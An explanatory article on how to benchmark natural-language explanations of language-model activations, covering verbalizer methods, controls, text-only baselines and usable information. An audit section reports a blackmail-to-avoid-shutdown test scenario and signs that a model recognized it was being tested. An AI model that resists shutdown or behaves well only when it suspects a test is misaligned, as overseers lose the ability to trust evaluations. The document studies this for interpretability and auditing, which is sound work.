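# How to test whether natural-language explanations of a language model's internals carry real information

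## How language models are used to explain activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Since early 2024, researchers have developed several methods in which a second language model describes these activations in plain English or answers questions about them. The model being studied is called the target model, and the second model is called the explainer, or the verbalizer in many papers.

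Researchers use language models to explain activations because a model's activations may hold information that never appears in its output, such as a fact it retrieved or a plan for the next line of a poem. Older tools recover some of this information in a more limited form. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, detects one property that researchers chose in advance. The "logit lens" turns an activation into a ranking of single words. A language model used as an explainer can describe an activation in ordinary English, but it also has its own knowledge and will produce fluent text whether or not the activation gave it any information.

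### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as a running sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

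$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the input to layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP part takes $h'_\ell$, the sum of the first two terms, and processes each position separately. It often retrieves facts. Below, an activation is the value of $h$ at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

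Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so an activation contains traces of the current token and earlier tokens, along with whatever the model has retrieved or worked out so far. An explainer that receives the activation receives all of this at once.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a target model (trains a finished model further) on invented biographies, including one of a woman called Alice, from Norway. The team runs the target on the sentence "Alice is packing her suitcase", saves the activations, and asks the explainer which country Alice is from. The answer is in the target's weights but not in the sentence. If the target retrieved the fact while processing the name, the activation over "Alice" should contain some trace of Norway. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how an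 explainer can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE: one activation placed in a prompt

The two earliest methods need no training of the explainer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a procedure that would go like this for Alice:

1. Run the target on the suitcase sentence and save the activation over "Alice" at some layer.
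2. If the explainer is a different model, convert the vector into that model's format with a learned mapping. If it is the same model, leave the vector alone.
3. Start running the explainer on a second prompt, for instance "The country that X comes from is".
4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the explainer's own activation over "X" with the saved one ("patching"), and let the computation continue until the explainer produces words.

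The wording of the second prompt determines what the model outputs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose "The capital of X is" and "Tell me facts about X". They also use a pattern of repetitions, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which leads the model to name what the patched activation represents. In one experiment, they took the activation over the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The input was the same three words each time, so the differences must have come from the activations.

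Patching cuts the explainer off from the original sentence, so no more information about the suitcase can reach it afterwards. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the explainer's remaining layers can add information that the patched activation never held. This is a serious problem in the Alice example, because if the explainer is a copy of the target, its later layers can retrieve Norway even when the activation contains only the name. The explainer's output may therefore contain more information than the activation. It may also contain less. Barez and colleagues point out that nobody trained the explainer to accept a vector inserted in the middle of a prompt, so its output can distort or lose some of the activation's information.

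Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed nearly the same method at about the same time. Their prompt consists of a placeholder and a request to repeat or summarise the "message" at that spot. In their main experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they used five copies of the placeholder, overwrote all five with the saved activation at layer 3, and began the model's reply with a promise to summarise. The output runs to whole sentences, so it can be unclear how much of it came from the activation. If the explainer writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held that whole thought, or it may have held only "Mount Everest" and the explainer added a likely continuation.

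To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues give each word of the output a relevancy score:

$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

The score for a word $t_i$ is its probability given the prompt $I$, the words written so far and the activation $h$, minus its probability without $h$. After "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is low. In the case of Alice, the score would not show whether the activation contained the answer. If the explainer's first word were "Norway", the score could be high even if the activation had supplied only her name and the explainer had worked out the country itself.

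### LatentQA and activation oracles: an explainer trained to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned an explainer model to answer open-ended questions about activations. They call the task LatentQA and the fine-tuning method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). The training needs activations whose content is known. To get them, Pan and colleagues start a conversation with an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and add an ordinary user message. They run the target model on this conversation and save its activations. A separate language model writes questions and answers about how the assistant will behave, and the explainer learns to produce each answer from the activations and the question.

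An explainer given the activations over the instruction could simply recover the word "pirate" from them. For part of the training, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the activations over later tokens. The task remains solvable because attention has already carried some information about the instruction to those tokens. In those cases the explainer can't read the instruction from its own activations, but the correct answer is still something that the text stated.

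The standard set-up takes activations from layer 15 of the target and inserts them at the bottom of a fine-tuned copy. LIT can pass along a vector for every token of the input, whereas Patchscopes passes along only one. In the Alice example, the explainer would receive the activations for the whole suitcase sentence and, as text, the question "Which country is Alice from?" Her name now reaches the explainer through both the activations and the question.

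An activation oracle is the same kind of explainer with a broader education. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that gives the number of the layer, then a row of question marks as placeholders, one for each activation, then the question. At layer 1 of the oracle they add each saved vector $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ over its placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

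The fraction keeps the saved vector's direction and discards its length, and the factor in front scales it to the length of the activation it is added to. One oracle can therefore accept vectors from different layers, or even the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen's team adds the vectors because overwriting, as LIT does, made the activations grow too large during training.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the instruction questions of Pan and colleagues. The second is yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, the oracle receives activations from a run of up to 20 tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or just after. This third task needs no labels, so examples can be made from any text in practically unlimited numbers.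 It also trains the oracle directly to recover input text from activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then use the oracles to find information that is absent from the text, a task the training never covered. In one test, the target is a model that others had fine-tuned to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers save the target's activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the word, then ask the oracle what the word is. They had trained the oracle on the original model, before the fine-tuning, so the oracle's own weights could not link this target to its secret word. An explainer that LIT makes from a copy of Alice's target, by contrast, would start with everything stored in the target's weights.

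### Natural language autoencoders: rebuilding the activation from the description

All question-answering explainers need training examples with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, avoid the need for known answers. Their method counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

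Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes the arrangement as three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which stays frozen. The second is the explainer, which takes an activation and writes a description. The third, the reconstructor, takes only the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

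$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $z$ is the explainer's description of $h$ and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The explainer learns by reinforcement learning: in the version for open models it writes several descriptions of the same activation, each earns a reward that is higher the smaller its rebuilding error, and training makes the better ones more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

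When both models started as plain copies of the target, the explainer wrote nonsense. The team therefore first fine-tuned them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Opus 4.5 saw only snippets of text, not activations, and was instructed to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where each snippet ends. The explainer thus learned how to talk about inner processing from another model's guesses about text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Phrasing an explanation as a report on the target's thinking therefore doesn't make it better evidence.

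The autoencoder writes its explanation without being asked a question. In the Alice example, it might write that the text concerns a woman and a journey, and it might or might not mention Norway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the lack of a question an advantage. If an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the target represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question, but an autoencoder that mentions Russian unprompted had no question to guess from.

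The explainer could also earn a high reward by copying out the input, since a copy should allow a good reconstruction. The same researchers acknowledge this, and some of their explanations do quote the context word for word. The reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers, so when it reads "Alice" it may well compute the Norway part of the activation itself, and mentioning Norway would then add little to the explainer's reward. The researchers argue that length limits wholesale copying, because descriptions stay under 500 tokens and the activations in training come from longer passages. That argument is reasonable for long transcripts, but not for inputs as short as the suitcase sentence, which would fit into 500 tokens many times over.

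### Four routes to the right answer

Suppose an explainer says "Norway". It could have got there in any of these ways:

1. From the input text. Let the sentence be "Alice is flying home to Oslo" instead. The activations carry traces of those words, and the explainer recovers them and works out the country.
2. From the explainer's own knowledge. The explainer recovers only the name, and the biography is in its own weights, as it would be if the explainer were a copy of the target.
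3. From the question. "Is Alice from Norway?" invites a yes. Even the open question reveals that the answer is a country, and it supplies a first name that is more common in some countries than in others.
4. From the target's activations. The target retrieved Norway when it processed the name, the activation contains a trace of this, and the explainer puts the trace into words.

A language model can answer questions about activations by recovering the input text from them and then reasoning from that text, which is called text inversion. This is quite feasible. Li and colleagues trained a separate model only to reconstruct the input, and its reconstructions were close when it had the activations for all tokens, but worse when it had those for a single token.

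Interpretability researchers hope to find privileged information, which is information about the target that can be obtained from its internals but not from its input and output text. Li and colleagues take the term from philosophy, where it applies to knowledge of an agent's state that nobody can observe directly. Under a strict reading of this definition, if the target readily outputs "Norway" when asked about Alice, her country is not privileged information, even if the explainer got it from the activations. We can use the Alice example to test whether an explainer is able to report information encoded in the target. Whether that ability is useful depends on cases where the target does not output the information or refuses to.

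The routes can also mix. In a summary of the work on activation oracles, Anthropic describes a target model that represents various facts about a user but has never combined them. An oracle trained to guess demographics infers from these facts that the user is Irish. The facts came from the activations, but the report is false as a statement about what the target has inferred.

Explainers usually start as copies of the target because copies usually work better than other models. Barez and colleagues count this as indirect support for the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model has an advantage in interpreting its own internals. But a copy also knows the same facts as the target, and would do better on questions like Alice's for that reason alone. The survey is also cautious about the hypothesis. The evidence against it includes an experiment by Song and colleagues, in which models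 were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models. It also includes Li and colleagues' finding that a model given only the input text can match the explainers on standard tests.

### What is at stake in an audit

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The team could check many of the findings in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Russian came up in the explanations long before the reply began, so the team suspected faulty training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Because the data confirmed the suspicion, the finding does not depend on why Russian appeared in the explanations.

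Some findings cannot be checked directly. In one simulation, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion of a test in its written reasoning, but the explanation of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model's actual view of its situation as unobservable, so they relied on indirect checks. The measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. It also rose and fell when they steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector associated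 with being tested.

As in the Alice example, the first two of those results could come from the explainer's own knowledge. An explainer that recovered the text of a SWE-bench problem, and recognised it from its own training, would also write that this is a benchmark. It would do so more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often after a rewrite. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way, because the researchers changed the activations and left the prompt as it was. An auditor needs to know which model recognised the test. If the target did, its good behaviour in the blackmail scenario may not carry over to real use. If only the explainer did, the auditor has learned nothing about the target that was not already in the transcript.

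## Deciding what the benchmark must show

An explanation can be right in several ways, and evidence for one of them says little about the others. Researchers who build a benchmark therefore have to choose which claim it tests. Suppose the target that learned Alice's biography reads "Alice is packing her suitcase" and continues with "for the flight home to Oslo". A researcher might claim any of these things for an explanation of its activations:

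1. The activations encode a property of the input, for instance that the sentence is about travel.
2. The target has added knowledge or conclusions of its own, for instance that Alice is from Norway.
3. The content named in the explanation causes the behaviour: the target wrote "Oslo" because it had retrieved Norway.
4. The explanation helps someone do a task, such as predicting what the target will write next.

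These run roughly from weakest to strongest, but an explanation can be useful without meeting the other three. For example, it can help an auditor notice an overlooked line in a long transcript, even if the target model didn't use that line.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that defeats the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The activations encode a property of the input | The explainer names the property more often than it does with an activation from another input | The score is the same with the wrong activation |
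| The target has added knowledge or conclusions | The explainer is right where neither the text nor its own knowledge supplies the answer | A model with only the text does as well, or the answers follow the explainer's knowledge where the two models differ |
| The named content causes the behaviour | Changing that content in the activations changes the behaviour in the predicted direction | A comparable change without that content has much the same effect |
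| The explanation helps with a task | A reader scores higher with the input and the explanation than with the input alone | The reader gains nothing, or gains as much from an explanation of another input |

Many published tests check only the claim about the input. For example, a test question might be what currency is used in a country that the text names. Li and colleagues point out that such questions can reveal whether the target has discarded part of its input, but not whether it has added anything. A good score means that the country's name was still present in the activations and that one of the two models knew the currency.

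### Reading a result against its control

The last column of the table follows a standard that Eftekharizadeh (2026) developed in *What Would Falsify It?* for the related question of whether a model, when it explains an earlier answer, draws on whatever produced that answer or makes up a plausible story. Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence: they trace an effect to a few components, they change the output by inserting activations from another run, or they recover the relevant variable from the activations. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes all three from causal use ("present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used") and argues that a model could show all of them without using the variable.

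The remedy is to pair every favourable number with a null. This is a second run of the same procedure, as similar as possible, but without the identity of the variable in question. Only the excess counts:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention that is supposed to work through the variable $C$, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the null.

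Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how much the choice of null matters. The experiments use multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a "domain expert" endorses a wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so it certainly influenced the answers, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations almost perfectly recovered which option the expert had named (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Editing the activations along this direction shifted the model's explanation more than editing them along a random direction with similar statistics.

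The result would have passed with only that control. But Eftekharizadeh also refitted the direction with the expert's options scrambled, so that it no longer carried any information about what the expert had endorsed. The scrambled version reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The result failed because a rule fixed before the test required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the scrambled version's share to be below 50 percent.

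In a simpler example from the same experiments, copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it moved the explanation's word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where changing the expert's option itself moves them by 1. Copying from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. Almost any inserted activation would have had an effect, and the expert's choice made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

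Eftekharizadeh requires a positive result to exceed its null and pass a check that the two edits were similar in size. A fourth model met the criterion on one measure, but its edits were unequal in size, so the causal reading remains doubtful. Eftekharizadeh treats a negative result only as "not established", because the model might use the variable at another layer or in a form that the intervention missed. Likewise, if an explainer fails to find Norway, the benchmark shows only that this explainer doesn't find it on these prompts, and the target model may still have retrieved it.

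### What "real information" can mean

The term "privileged information" suggests that an explanation contains something missing from the text. In one standard sense, this is impossible. Shannon's information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Let $x$ be the input, $\theta$ the target's weights and $h = f_\theta(x)$ the activation. Let $Y$ be any fact about how the target handles $x$, and $Z$ an explanation made from $h$. Then

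$$I(Y; Z \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

An observer who has the input and the weights can rerun the target and compute $h$ exactly, so the explanation reduces no uncertainty about the target. Random sampling doesn't change this, because an activation contains no information about the target's future random draws.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that the representation of a sentence in BERT, an early language model, can't provide more information about a property such as a word's part of speech than the sentence does. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt whether probing makes sense as science. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) concludes instead that Shannon's measure of information is wrong for this purpose. By that measure, an encrypted document is as informative about its topic as the decrypted version, and a code that assigns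 every sentence its own arbitrary number is as informative as BERT.

"Real information" therefore has to mean information that a particular reader can use and couldn't otherwise work out. A reader without the target's weights can't get Norway from the suitcase sentence, so an explanation that mentions Norway is informative even in Shannon's sense. Auditors at an AI company have the weights, but they can't interpret those billions of numbers, so they lack a feasible way to compute the answer.

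Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure for such readers. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, and define the reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$, after seeing $X$, as

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The term $f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The formula gives the lowest average surprise that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers this surprise. It equals Shannon's measure when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule. With a more limited $\mathcal{V}$, processing the data can increase usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues call this creating usable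 information, while *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously describes it as making existing information easier to use.

A benchmark can measure the value of an explanation by its uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{score}(\text{input and explanation}) - \text{score}(\text{input alone})$$

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from the same difference when they evaluate written justifications for a model's answers. If the score is the average log probability that the reader gives to the true answer, and the reader applies the best rules in $\mathcal{V}$, uplift equals the conditional form of usable information:

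$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Accuracy is a coarser score than information gain. If a reader goes from 55% to 95% sure of a correct answer, it has gained information, but its accuracy hasn't changed. In theory, information gain can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader be able to ignore what it is shown. Real readers sometimes believe a false explanation, so the measured gain can be negative.

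### A long multiplication

Suppose a target reads "7,483 × 6,259" and computes the product, 46,836,097, without writing it down. A reader has ten seconds and no calculator, and has to give the thousands digit, which is 6. From the input alone the reader can only guess among ten digits, which leaves $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of uncertainty. Now give the reader explanations that state the product, and suppose that over many such problems they are right about the digit 90% of the time. A sensible reader puts 90% on the stated digit and spreads the rest over the other nine. The remaining uncertainty is

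$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{9} \approx 0.8 \text{ bits}$$

The explanations give a reader without a calculator about 2.5 bits of usable information, raising accuracy from 10% to 90%, but they give no uplift to a reader who has one. The explanation "the model is multiplying two four-digit numbers" is true but gives neither reader any uplift. A published uplift therefore means little without a description of the reader. The most informative reader to test is the kind of person or model that would use the explanations in practice.

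Uplift supports the claim that explanations help, but it does not show that the target computed anything. In this example, the reader would gain the same 2.5 bits if the explainer recovered the two factors from the activations and multiplied them itself. Problems that the target gets wrong are better for testing whether it did the computation. If the target arrived at 46,831,097, an explainer that reads the target's result should report that wrong product, while one that recovers the factors and multiplies them correctly will report the right one.

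The reader must have the input in both conditions, because comparing a reader who has only the explanation with one who has only the input would penalise the explanation for leaving out what the input already supplies. Hewitt and colleagues found the same problem in probing. For ELMo, another early language model, the usual comparison gave the middle layer 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond a baseline of plain word vectors, and the top layer 0.16. When the probes received the baseline alongside each layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent gap between the layers came from information the baseline already had.

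If the reader will normally know the target's output too, the baseline should include it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues make this point with justifications that only restate the question and answer. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, a model might answer "refrigerator" and justify it with "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two older metrics gave sentences like this high scores because they contain enough information to predict the answer easily. *REV* compares each justification with a restatement like this, so a justification that adds nothing to it scores about zero.

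### Where the true answers come from

A benchmark needs answers that its builders know independently of the explainer. The easiest source is the input itself, which can supply answers such as the sentiment of a review or the country named in a sentence. These answers can test only whether activations encode the input.

To test for added knowledge, researchers can implant it by fine-tuning, as in the Alice example, the Taboo test and PersonaQA (a test with invented people). They then know what the target has learned, but not whether it retrieves a given fact while reading a given prompt. If it doesn't, there is nothing for the explainer to find, so its failure isn't evidence about how well it works.

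The target's later behaviour is another source of correct answers. Researchers save activations partway through a task, ask the explainer what the target will do next, and then let the target continue. This method needs no fine-tuning, and the answer isn't in the text so far. But the answer may be easy to guess from that text, and the continuation is partly random.

For claims about causes, the true answer has to come from an intervention. Eftekharizadeh ran every question with and without the expert's sentence, because the models already chose the named option about 22% of the time without it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate a computation inside a model, intervenes on the activations themselves. It pairs each input with a fixed alternative input, copies parts of the activations from one run to the other, and measures how the answer changes.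 Each part therefore only takes values that the model would really produce. The pairing has to stay fixed because it determines what the test measures. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model favors "Mary" over a name that isn't in the sentence, not whether it can work out who received the apple. The team also trained a model to carry out this task by a known mechanism, which gave them a complete answer key. *MIB* doesn't evaluate explanations in English, but a benchmark for them could get its answers about causes in the same way.

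### Questions that the text does not give away

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning, before they answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, use these to write questions about what the target hasn't yet written. They were dissatisfied with the LatentQA training data, which asks about details of a prompt. In their view it teaches an oracle little beyond text inversion, and may teach it to guess when the activations don't contain the answer. Their procedure has three steps:

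1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a complete chain of thought by the target and splits it into a prefix and a suffix.
2. It writes a question about the suffix that should be hard to answer from the text of the prefix, but plausibly answerable from the prefix's activations.
3. The oracle receives activations from the prefix and has to answer.

For example, a target model might work out that 28 numbers meet some condition and then check this by listing them all. Sonnet could split the text after "28" and write a question about how the target will check its result.

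Bauer and colleagues use these questions for training, but the recipe would also work for a test set, with two further checks. The first is needed because Sonnet only judges that a question is hard to answer from the text. The builders should give the prefix to a text-only model and drop the questions it gets right. The second is needed because the suffix is only one of many continuations the target might have written. In the example, the target might have checked its result with a formula on another run, and then the activations would not have determined the answer.

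The same team's benchmark, AObench, has eleven evaluations. Some test whether an oracle can report information absent from the text, such as a Taboo word or the answer the target would give if interrupted mid-reasoning. Others check whether the oracle's answers are specific, or whether it can at least identify the subject of the text. One gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ.

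An oracle trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe scored 0.244 on a scale adjusted so that guessing scores about zero. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the score to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The improvement is consistent across training runs, but the average combines scores that measure different things. An oracle can raise its average by being less vague or by recognising the topic, and neither would show that it reports more of what the target model has computed. The separate scores are more useful than the average for testing that.

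*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria for a good question about a chain of thought and presents nine tasks built to meet them.

The labels should be objective, meaning that someone else could regenerate them and get nearly the same ones. A single run of the target model isn't enough for this. If a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it might produce 10, 37 or 86 from the same starting point, and one draw won't reveal a bias towards low numbers. So Ivanova and colleagues run the target many times. In a task on whether the model is about to stop reasoning, they generate 50 continuations from each point. They label the point "yes" if the reasoning ends 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if it goes on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discard points that meet neither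 condition. Elsewhere they insert "So, the answer is:" in the middle of the reasoning and read off the probability of each option.

The task should be nontrivial, meaning that a language model can't already solve it by reading the chain of thought. This model, the text monitor, is GPT-5.2, with or without a few labelled examples.

The benchmark should be **tractable**, meaning that a perfect method could succeed at it. This is hard to verify, because if every method scores near chance, the signal may be either subtle or absent. For example, most methods score near chance at recognising an untypical answer.

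**The benchmark should be free of confounders**, so that no shortcut predicts the label. One task asks whether a chain of thought is near its end. Long chains are more likely to be, so Ivanova and colleagues balance the two labels within each range of lengths and for each prompt. Another task asks whether a model followed a hint from a "Stanford professor" or reached the answer independently. When hints could be wrong, monitors reached an AUC above 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) just by checking whether the answer was correct, so the final version uses only correct hints. Text inversion, which means recovering text from activations, can also be a confounder. If a task hides the start of the reasoning from both a probe and a text monitor, only the probe can recover the hidden words, using later activations.

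The table gives scores for text monitors and for probes trained on each task. Unless noted otherwise, the score is the share of positive cases identified multiplied by the share of negative cases identified, so flipping a coin would score 0.25. "New domain" means a method was trained or tuned on a different kind of problem from the one it was tested on.

| Question | Source of the true answer | Result |
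|---|---|---|
| Is the model about to stop reasoning? | 50 continuations | New domain: all probes have an AUC above 0.90; text monitors score below chance |
| Will the model (Gemma) use a command to delete itself in its next reply? | 30 continuations | Two of three kinds of probe do best; text monitors are moderately above chance |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence that the model later reports? | 15 runs with this reasoning, against 100 ordinary runs | No method exceeds 0.48; all are near chance in a new domain |
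| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | 50 runs with the opinion and 50 without | Best monitor 0.825, linear probe 0.809; both fall to chance in a new domain |
| Did the professor's hint sway the answer? | 50 runs with the hint and 50 without | Monitors 0.77, probes 0.60 to 0.66; in a new domain the best probe has 0.67 and a monitor without examples 0.46 |
| Is this answer untypical for the model? | At least 200 runs | Most methods are close to chance |
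| Is this reasoning unusually long or short for the prompt? | 200 runs | Monitors beat linear probes; a probe that reads the whole sequence matches the strong monitors |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | Answers forced after each sentence | Best probe explains 42% of the variance, best monitor 25%; all fail in new domains |
| Which earlier sentences matter for the answer? | Change in the model's predictions after deletions | No method does particularly well |

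On the task in the first row, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which sees only the text, also far outperformed GPT-5.2, so that row doesn't prove that the activations contain something the text lacks. The text contained the signal, but the monitor failed to use it and answered "yes" to at least 93% of the cases in the new domain. The classifier and the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor had a handful at most. A task can thus be nontrivial in Ivanova and colleagues' sense and still be solvable from the text. Such a task should count as evidence for privileged information only if a text-only model with the same training fails at it.

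The tasks are also hard for explainers. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles directly on the tasks, and the oracles could match simple linear probes but never significantly beat them.

### Looking for steps that the target never wrote

The multiplication example assumed that an explainer can report an intermediate result that the target computed without writing it down. Researchers have tested this with natural language autoencoders for the open models Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each target 897 school competition problems and made it answer immediately, without written reasoning. The autoencoder then described the activation at the last position before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether the description contained the target's answer, its method, its intermediate values and a coherent line of reasoning.

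Few descriptions looked as impressive as the one for Gemma on the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which contained the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Gemma got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. In those cases, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at reasoning that could have led to the answer, but only 16% looked at all like a chain of thought. For the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, only one description looked at all like a chain of thought. The results for Llama were similar, and Qwen2.5's descriptions were much worse.

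The same pattern would appear if the explainer recovered the problem and the likely answer and made up the steps between them, since it is easier to invent reasoning for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The researchers therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as accurately from the best of ten inventions as from the genuine description, though a single invention usually did worse. An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B gave stronger reason to suspect made-up steps. Given activations from the problem text, it produced convincing solutions with the right answer, apparently just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong.

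One of Gemma's errors shows how hard it is to confirm even a good explanation. The problem asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed this idea from the description and steered Gemma with the resulting change in the rebuilt activation, Gemma answered 6. But Opus 4.7 could guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Steering with vectors from unrelated problems also worked about as well. Across 65 candidate cases, a problem's own vector corrected 11 answers, and a vector from a random other problem corrected 10.

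Low scores on this test don't necessarily mean that the explainers missed something, because Gemma may not yet have computed an answer to many of these problems at the layer the autoencoder reads. Small probes trained on limited data predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time from the final layer. From the autoencoder's layer, which is earlier, they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time.

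## Comparing with a model that sees only the text

The easiest test of an explainer is to ask the same questions of a model that sees the target model's input text but not its activations. If this text-only baseline does just as well, the explainer's correct answers are not evidence that it found anything in the activations beyond the input text.

The baseline is a copy of the model that the explainer started from. For every question in the benchmark, it receives the question and the text that the target read, both as plain text. The evaluator scores its answers by the same rule as the explainer's and compares the two scores. Li and colleagues argued for this baseline by running it on a test that earlier researchers had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LIT.

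### Six tasks on which the text was enough

The test uses simple facts. For example, the target is given the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the explainer has to complete the phrase "The official currency of" from the target's activations. LIT uses all of these activations, while Patchscopes uses only the last. The text-only model is given the fragment and the phrase, with no examples and no training for the task. The target, the explainer and the text-only model are all versions of one model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. An answer is correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. The explainers' scores are averages over activations from the first 15 layers.

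| The model has to name | Questions | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| A food's country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| An athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
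| An athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| A product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
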